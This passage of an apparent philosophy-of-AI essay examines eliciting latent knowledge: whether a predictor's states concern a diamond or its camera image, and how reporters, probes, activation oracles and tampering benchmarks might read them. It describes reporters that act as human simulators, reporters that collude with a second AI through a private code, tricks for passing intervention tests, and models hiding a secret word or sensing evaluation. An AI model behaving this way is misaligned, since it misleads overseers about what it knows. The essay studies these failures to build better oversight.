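Opening a vault takes longer than looking at a screen, so developers would probably use both methods. Suppose raters judge 10,000 scenes from the screen and someone opens the vault in another 100. On average, the first group contains 100 fakes and the second contains one. The camera unit then conflicts with one of the 10,100 judgements and the diamond unit with 100, so each opening would have to count as much as 100 ratings for the two units to fit the judgements equally well. There is also a 37% chance that the 100 openings include no fake, in which case they don't favour the diamond unit at any weight.

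A state that represents "human beliefs" might represent that the rater believes the diamond is there, or it might represent the content of that belief, which is simply that the diamond is there. If a fake feed has fooled the rater, only the first is true. The same rankings fit both, so even if training follows the rater's beliefs, the resulting states may not be about beliefs.

Children learn many words from adults who approve or correct what they say. Adults are sometimes wrong, yet a child's word "dog" is still about dogs, not about what adults take to be dogs. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could say the same of a model tuned on human judgements. But the child also meets dogs, gets bitten or licked, and sometimes finds out that an adult was mistaken. If adult approval were all that shaped the child's use of the word, it would be much less obvious what the word was about.

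*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. For example, a model that represented only what people believe about medicine might still give good medical advice. This kind of competence is less useful to the vault's owner, who needs help with the scenes in which people outside the vault believe something false.

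### When the raters want the truth

The first two rows of the table have the same numbers, although their raters have different aims. Suppose one team is told to prefer the true answer and another to prefer the answer that fits the picture. Both see only the screen, so they give the same ratings, even when the feed is fake. If the rest of the training is the same, the two networks tuned on each team's ratings end up with the same weights. Is the first network wrong about a fake feed and the second right?

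One can reasonably argue from Millikan's account of derived functions that the first network's states have the function of tracking the diamond, even though this particular set of ratings rewarded the image. Developers may have kept the practice of asking raters for true answers because the resulting models had been more accurate than others. The states could then derive their function from that practice.

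But the aim doesn't explain why any particular weight survived, because every update would have been the same without it. A theory that bases a state's function on what kept the state in place therefore has to treat the two networks alike.

The aim of rewarding truth can change what training selects for, but only if the raters discover their mistakes and correct their ratings. Suppose someone opens the vault at the end of each month. The first team would change its ratings of the fake scenes, because those ratings had failed by the team's own standard, while the second team would leave its ratings alone, because the answers did fit the picture. Further training on the two sets of ratings would then favour different units.

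RLHF adds another link, the reward model, where errors can enter. The diamond affects the image, the image affects the rater's belief, the belief affects the ranking, the rankings train the reward model, and the reward model's scores train the language model. If the reward model has learned to score confident answers above correct ones, the language model learns to sound confident, whatever the raters wanted. The distality problem originally concerned which link in the chain from the diamond to the network's input a variable represents. Training on judgements creates a second chain, from the diamond to the training signal, and the same problem arises for it.

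### Rewards that depend on the stone

If the reward depends on opening the vault, this second chain is shorter but still exists. Someone must look at the pedestal and enter a result, or a scale must register a weight, and the update uses that record. A unit that fired exactly when "diamond" was going to be recorded would agree with the reward at least as often as the diamond unit does. A thief who bribes the inspector can therefore corrupt the reward, as the fake feed did by fooling the raters.

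Natural selection needs no such record. An artificial counterpart would be a robot that carries the only copy of its weights and runs out of power unless it finds a working socket. Developers almost always train from records, so the most they can usually do is choose a record that can't easily differ from the fact. For example, it is better to have the inspector handle the stone than look at an image of it on a screen.

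Rewards, unlike a prediction loss, also let developers decide how much a rare mistake matters. Suppose a robot moves the stone to a safe each evening. It earns 1 point for a successful move and loses c points if it reaches for a stone that isn't there. A robot guided by the camera unit reaches in 91 scenes out of 100 and fails in one of them, so it averages (90 − c)/100 points per scene, while a robot guided by the diamond unit averages 0.90.

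| Cost of reaching for nothing | Guided by camera unit | Guided by diamond unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 50 points | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 points | −0.10 | 0.90 |

Telling a fairly steady fake from a real diamond saved a predictor 0.0006 bits per frame, which hardly justifies the capacity it takes. Here the developers can make the same distinction worth half a point or more per scene by increasing the penalty for a mistake.

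But no reward can add information that the inputs don't contain. If the thief also wipes the log, the robot receives the same inputs that a real diamond would have produced, so it has to act the same way in both cases. When c is above 90, the best it can do is never reach for the stone. The reward then makes the robot more cautious about every diamond image without helping it pick out the fakes.

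On a consumer-based theory, such a robot's states can still be about the stone. The state that makes the arm reach has led to success only when there was a stone to grasp, never when there was just an image of one. So training on outcomes can give a state distal content even if the robot can't distinguish true instances of the state from false ones.

### Robots that learn to act

Vision-language-action models come closest to this among current systems. They take in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce movements for a robot. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière name Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples. Developers train these models on images, text, readings of the robot's posture, recorded movements and task descriptions. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, this training keeps some internal states because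 they contribute to actions that bring about a particular result in the world.

On this view, connecting a language model to a robot body isn't enough to give the model's states new content. In SayCan, an older system, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so they add no content to its states. Similarly, a model that receives images "still needs the right learning history" to represent more than patterns of pixels.

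Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with a thought experiment in an earlier version of their paper. In it, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over a lifetime, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. Its data would be far richer than text, but the network would only have learned to continue records of other people's dealings with the world, which doesn't by itself make its states about that world.

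This matters for vision-language-action models because much of their training is imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. The training signal is the demonstrator's movement, which raises the same problem as a rater's ranking. If the demonstrator steers from the camera image, the recording of a scene with a fake feed shows an arm reaching for a stone that isn't there, and imitation favours the camera unit. If the demonstrator stands in the vault, the arm stays still and imitation favours the diamond unit. Developers who throw out failed demonstrations remove the first kind of recording, but they also remove the scenes with fake feeds, so the two units then do equally well.

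Training on the robot's own attempts gives a better reason to include the stone in the content, because an arm that closes on air has failed whatever the camera showed. The network also gets further evidence from the gripper, which registers no resistance when it misses the stone. But this evidence arrives only after the robot has acted, and a state that guides the reach has to form beforehand.

Grasping would also succeed with a glass copy of the same size and weight as the diamond, so this training selects for something like *graspable stone on the pedestal* unless the reward also depends on what the stone is made of. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this, suggesting that a model may track whatever matters for prediction, reward or control without dividing up the world as people do.

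### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models*, a 2025 paper by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals that take many steps. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices contain an approximate model of its environment. The model gives the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another. It becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to the best possible performance and as the agent can handle longer goals. The theorem might seem to show that any sufficiently capable agent represents the world itself.

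The proof derives the model from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp with probability 0.7. We offer the agent a choice between two bets on ten presses, that the lamp will light at most k times or that it will light more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The chance that the lamp lights at most six times is 35%, and the chance that it lights at most seven times is 62%. An ideal agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7. The change at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability, and longer series of presses give more precise estimates.

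The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always observes the complete state. What the theorem can show about the vault depends on the last assumption. If the states are camera images, a capable agent contains a model of how its actions lead from one image to the next, and a real diamond and a perfect fake are the same state. If the states include whether the diamond is there, the agent's model covers the diamond, but only because we have assumed that the agent can observe whether it is there.

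If each state of the vault always produced a unique sensor reading, we could replace "the diamond is there" with a description of that reading throughout the theorem, and the agent's choices, the probabilities and the proof would be unchanged. The theorem therefore can't show that the agent represents the diamond rather than the reading, because it describes the environment only by which states follow which.

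The theorem also does not identify a vehicle. It recovers the model from what the agent does, so an enormous table that listed an action for every goal and situation would also count as containing a model. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour must reflect certain information, but it does not guarantee that any unit or direction inside the agent carries that information in a form that a reporter could read.

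A more realistic agent would receive only the camera feed and the event log, while its goals would concern the stone. It would have good reason to estimate where the stone is, and the log might help. But like the robot whose log the thief has wiped, it couldn't act differently in two situations that gave it the same observations.

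## How definite machine-side content must be for translation

Even if training gives a predictor's states content, a reporter trained on a teacher's answers need not report that content. A flexible enough reporter can learn some interpretation of the predictor's states that makes the teacher's answers true, whatever the states are about.

### Readings that make any answer true

A reading of the sentence "The diamond is there" specifies the internal states in which the sentence counts as true. In the running example, the camera unit and the diamond unit have only three joint states. In scenes without fake feeds, the sentence is labeled true when both units fire and false when neither does. These labels don't determine whether it is true when only the camera unit fires, so two readings remain. The human simulator uses the one that counts the sentence as true in that case.

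Larger networks allow many more readings. Twenty units that are each on or off have 2^20, or 1,048,576, joint states. If the teacher labels 10,000 scenes that each produce a different state, 1,038,576 states have no label. A reading can count the sentence as true or false in each of these, so 2^1,038,576 readings fit all the labels. Even if the teacher chose each label by tossing a coin, some reading would make every label true, as long as no state received two different labels.

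Logicians know that sentences can be made true this easily. In logic, a model of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each simple predicate. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences is true in some model. Logicians often build such models out of numbers, and a reporter could build one out of the predictor's states. "Diamond" might then stand for the predictor's state for a lamp, if that made more of the teacher's answers true.

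More labels and a penalty on complicated readings exclude most of these, but not the human simulator's reading, which is just as simple and benefits from the teacher's mistakes. A reporter could also work out what the teacher would say and then choose a reading that makes that answer true. Each answer would be a faithful translation under some reading, but the reading would change to suit the teacher.

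Hungarian speakers can object when someone mistranslates Hungarian, but the predictor can't object when the reporter mistranslates its states, so we need some other constraint from the machine's side. Rewarding the reporter for true answers isn't enough, because a faithful translation of a mistaken state is false. A reporter that gave the right answer in such a case would be tracking the vault itself instead of translating the predictor.

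### What information, use and function rule out

Theories of content supply constraints of the missing kind. Each one excludes some bad reporters from the vault and lets others through.

| Constraint on the reading | Reporter it rules out | Reporter that can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information: the state covaries with what the reporter says | one that memorises labels and answers arbitrarily in new scenes | one that reads the camera unit, if no scene contains a fake feed |
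| Use: editing the state changes the forecasts as the reading implies | one that reads an idle unit, which has no effect on the forecasts | one that reads the camera unit as "the diamond is there" |
| Function: the reading explains why training kept the state | one that invents a new reading to suit each answer | one that reads the camera unit, if training rewarded only forecasts of images |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how hard it is to turn such constraints into a training method. The center received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and described counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

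Some proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary even when the footage doesn't, which favours the direct translator over the human simulator. But a reporter could also earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. Out of 10,000 scenes in the running example, 9,100 show a diamond and 100 of those are fakes. A reporter that answers "gone" in a random 100 of the 9,100 varies its answers as often as the direct translator, but on average it flags only about one fake. The information constraint would exclude this reporter because it requires answers to covary with the diamond, but checking that they do requires labelled fakes.

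Demski proposed an intervention test. Researchers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later computation, and ask a human whether the other answers are still plausible. A bad reporter can pass by monitoring one part of the predictor for edits, decoding any edit it finds as a description of an imaginary scene, and answering as a human would about that scene. Such an edit is smaller than one that changes everything that depends on the diamond, so the test uses the smaller edit. A stricter test would also check the predictor's own forecasts, such as what a robot arm's touch sensors will register when it reaches for the diamond. A reporter that relies on edits to a part that doesn't affect those forecasts would then fail.

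Another group of proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's activations. But the reporter and the second AI could develop a code. Nobody in the vault can check the far side of the moon, so the reporter could output "a meteorite just struck the far side of the moon" whenever a certain unit fires. On a consumer-based theory, this output might have content, because training adapted the reporter and the second AI to each other, but the content wouldn't be what the words mean in English.

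Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose a robber puts up a screen with a false picture, faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The direct translator keeps answering that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator abruptly switches to "there". This test requires similar internal states to represent similar situations. A predictor that stored facts as sentences would not meet this requirement, since inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning.

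Theories that base content on history suggest following each state from when it first appears in training. Some participants similarly proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, changing the reporter as little as possible from one predictor to the next. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may add a completely new way of predicting, with little weight at first. The reporter could then change less by adding a human simulator for the new part than by learning to translate it.

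### When several contents are acceptable

Even together, these constraints may leave a state with several possible contents. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some indeterminacy is harmless. He contrasts it with Saul Kripke's puzzle, in which a word's past uses fit any future use, so the word could mean anything. Readings that are too easy to assign have the same defect. Vague words don't, because a word like "bald" has borderline cases but clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Bergman thinks teleosemantics, like vagueness, leaves a limited range of candidates.

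Philosophers who agree on all the facts about the frog still disagree about which content a good theory should give the frog's state. Bergman takes this as evidence that the state has several contents, each useful for a different explanation.

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) calls the set of these contents the state's indeterminacy profile. A state with several contents can be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. Bergman argues that it can still guide behaviour and carry information, because its contents complement each other rather than conflict. In the basic version of teleosemantics he examines, the profile includes even the image on the frog's retina, though he allows that there may be good reasons to exclude it.

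In the vault, the harm depends on when the candidates differ. The table adds a thief who also wipes the log.

| | Genuine feed, diamond there | Fake feed, log intact | Fake feed, log wiped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera unit | fires | fires | fires |
| Diamond unit | fires | silent | fires |
| *The image shows a diamond* | true | true | true |
| *The image shows a diamond and the log is clean* | true | false | true |
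| *The diamond is there* | true | false | false |

The camera unit could be about the image or the diamond, and these contents differ in every scene with a fake feed. The diamond unit could be about the diamond or about the image combined with a clean log, and these differ only if the thief wipes the log. An owner who can rule that out doesn't need to know which content the diamond unit has. So a translator needs content only definite enough to separate the situations the owner cares about.

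Bergman expects less indeterminacy in states that take part in a lot of inference. He adopts Dretske's argument about learning new signs and adds that if a state has many uses, the conditions for any one use are poor candidates for its content. That leaves the condition that normally helps all of the uses succeed. Bergman calls this argument "somewhat impressionistic". The part that depends on learning also doesn't apply to a frozen network.

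Coelho Mollo and Millière call the traditional worry about indeterminacy misguided for scientific theories of content. This is plausible if the theory is meant to explain how a network performs its task, since the explanation may not need a content as precise as an English word. The philosopher Frances Egan treats everyday content as a gloss that theorists choose for their explanatory purposes. On her view, "diamond" could be a good gloss on the camera unit for someone explaining how the predictor usually works. But the owner can't use that gloss to decide whether to call the police, because the owner needs to know when the unit fires and what happens when the feed is fake.

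Christiano and colleagues avoid the question in their report on latent knowledge. They say that their counterexamples don't depend on how we define "knowledge", because the rejected methods clearly fail on any sensible definition. That seems right for a reporter that uses only the footage. A definition matters more when we want to show that a reporter has succeeded. One of their signs of knowledge is that the predictor's output has a much lower loss than it would if the opposite answer were true. A perfect fake feed removes this sign, so it's unclear whether there is any latent knowledge to report.

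### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

A more ambitious project would translate everything important that a system represents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a "thought logging" system that would list an AI's propositional attitudes over time. Propositional attitudes, such as belief and desire, are directed at something that can be true or false. In the paper's example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

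A list of active concepts wouldn't be enough, because if "steal" and "diamond" are both active, the system might represent that someone has stolen the diamond, that nobody has, or that it should steal the diamond itself. Chalmers also wants to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, so his "generalised attitudes" include goals and models of the world that don't require a mind, and even a thermostat has them.

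Chalmers relies on two familiar principles: what a state represents depends on the information it carries and on how the system uses it. He thinks the information principle works better for perception, the use principle works better for abstract concepts such as addition, and a complete theory will probably need both.

Current methods tend to rely on either use or information. Causal tracing, which locates the activations that matter for a particular output, relies on use. Researchers have used it to edit a language model so that it produces text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advising visitors to fly there. But given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief. Probes rely mainly on information, and each normally tests for one statement chosen in advance. Chalmers describes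 a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who train separate probes for names and countries, then another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can yield statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

Chalmers also discusses how content may depend on the environment. If a liquid on another planet looked just like water but had a different composition, the word "water" there would refer to that liquid. He suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". For the vault, the log entry might read, "The stone that usually produces such images is there." That entry would suit two identical predictors, one trained with diamonds and the other with glass copies, and it would be false when the feed was fake. But the entry "An image like this is on the screen" would fit the camera unit just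 as well. So descriptions help determine what kind of stone the state is about, but they don't help with the distality problem.

A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, objects that content is too underdetermined for thought logging. It appeals to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that incompatible interpretations can fit all the evidence about a speaker. If the same is true of an AI agent, the log depends partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up the view that the best interpretation of an agent determines its attitudes.

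This objection is strongest when behaviour is the only evidence. Chalmers also uses the network's weights, activations and history, which exclude many readings that fit the behaviour. A few alternatives remain, as the camera unit shows, but a log could list them. The owner would then read "image of a diamond, or diamond" and know that they can't answer the question from that entry.

### When the truth and the measurement differ

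Experiments can test reporters on cases where the truth differs from something that usually accompanies it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 quirky models.

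They then trained linear probes on Alice's examples, where the truth and the model's answer coincide as they did in Jayabahu's ally trials, and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and tested on Bob's hardest quarter. The gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87 on average, so 75% recovery corresponds to an AUROC of just under 0.8. CCS, which looks for consistent answers without using labels, recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the examples.

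Bob's mistaken sums depend on the correct ones, so a model might calculate the truth on the way to the mistake, but that can't be the whole explanation. The best method still recovered 86% in the harder test of another task, where the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another and Bob looks only for words like "not".

The results are good evidence that a probe can find something other than the model's output. But Alice's answers are always correct, so the probe could be detecting what Alice would say rather than what is true. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have to make Alice wrong in some cases where the model had other evidence of the truth. Adding a third character whose mistakes differed from Bob's wouldn't help if Alice were still always correct.

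Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unusual processing without reading a particular answer from it. They recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new outputs departed from this pattern. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This method doesn't require saying what each state is about, but the owner can't learn from an alarm for unusual processing whether the diamond is gone.

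*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets, one of which is closer to the vault example. In it, short Python programs put a Diamond object into a list called a vault, and a protector and a robber then run code that may change the list. Three measurements check the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the objects in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code makes the shine and the description look right.

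A base model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Researchers then try to turn it into a detector for the diamond itself. They have 5,000 trusted programs in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones without correct labels. In 40% of the untrusted programs, the diamond is there and all three measurements are positive. In another 10%, all three are positive although the diamond is gone.

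A detector that checks whether all the measurements are positive would be right on about 90% of the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues therefore measure AUROC only between real and fake positives, where this detector scores 0.5. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but don't reach the best possible performance. Detecting the diamond is easy when the training data include the correct labels, so the hard part is choosing the right reading without them.

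The code defines "the diamond is there" exactly, which is not possible for a real vault. It also shows why a predictor might not compute whether the diamond is there. If a robber has replaced the function that prints the description, the model can predict the printed word "Diamond" without computing whether the object is still in the list. Predicting the other measurements may still make that computation useful, unless the robber has tampered with them too.

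Later experiments hide a fact inside the model itself. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, without ever saying the word. They recovered it both by ordinary questioning and by examining the model's activations. The secret word shapes the model's hints, so researchers can check whether a method has found it without deciding whether an internal state is about a distant object or its image.

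### Answers in plain language

Researchers fix a probe's question in advance, but newer methods let people ask about activations in ordinary language. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, another language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, together with a question and its answer. For example, the prompt might have the target play a guard who believes a thief has taken the diamond. The answering model receives the resulting activations and is trained to output what the guard believes.

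The answer key therefore comes from the prompt. Using it assumes that the activations represent what the prompt describes, but the target model might treat the guard's belief as fiction or ignore it. A high score would then show that the answering model can recover the prompt, not that it can read the target's beliefs.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such models on more varied data, so that they can answer questions unlike those in training. The data include yes-or-no tasks and tasks that require predicting the text before or after an activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text alone. In the vault, an oracle could reconstruct the footage and report what a viewer would conclude, which would make it a human simulator.

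One remedy is to ask about information that the text doesn't contain. *Activation Oracles* does this with fine-tuned models, whose activations can encode facts learned in training but absent from the prompt. Researchers know what they trained into these models, so they can check the answers independently. A wrong answer still doesn't prove that the information is missing from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

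*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model, rather than a separate answering model, so that the persona has access to the model's internal states. This may make more information available, but the persona's answers also need a standard of correctness.

The standard is especially important for questions about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers take activations from three depths and swap the order of the options to cancel any preference for the one mentioned last. Even when they know the model is in an evaluation, they don't know which answer the oracle should give, since the model may not have noticed.

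The same issue arises if someone asks an oracle about the camera unit while the feed is fake and the pedestal is empty.

| What makes the oracle's answer correct | Correct answer about the diamond |
| --- | --- |
| It matches what the footage shows | "It is there" |
| It matches what someone finds in the vault | "It is gone" |
| It translates the unit, whose content is the diamond | "It is there" |
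| It translates the unit, whose content is the image | "The unit says only that the image shows one" |

An answer key based on interventions would be better than one based on text. Researchers could edit the predictor's activations and check whether the oracle's answers change to match the predictor's new forecasts. This would tie the answers to something the predictor uses. To tell the diamond from its image, though, they would need forecasts that differ between the two, such as whether a robot arm will close on a stone or on air.
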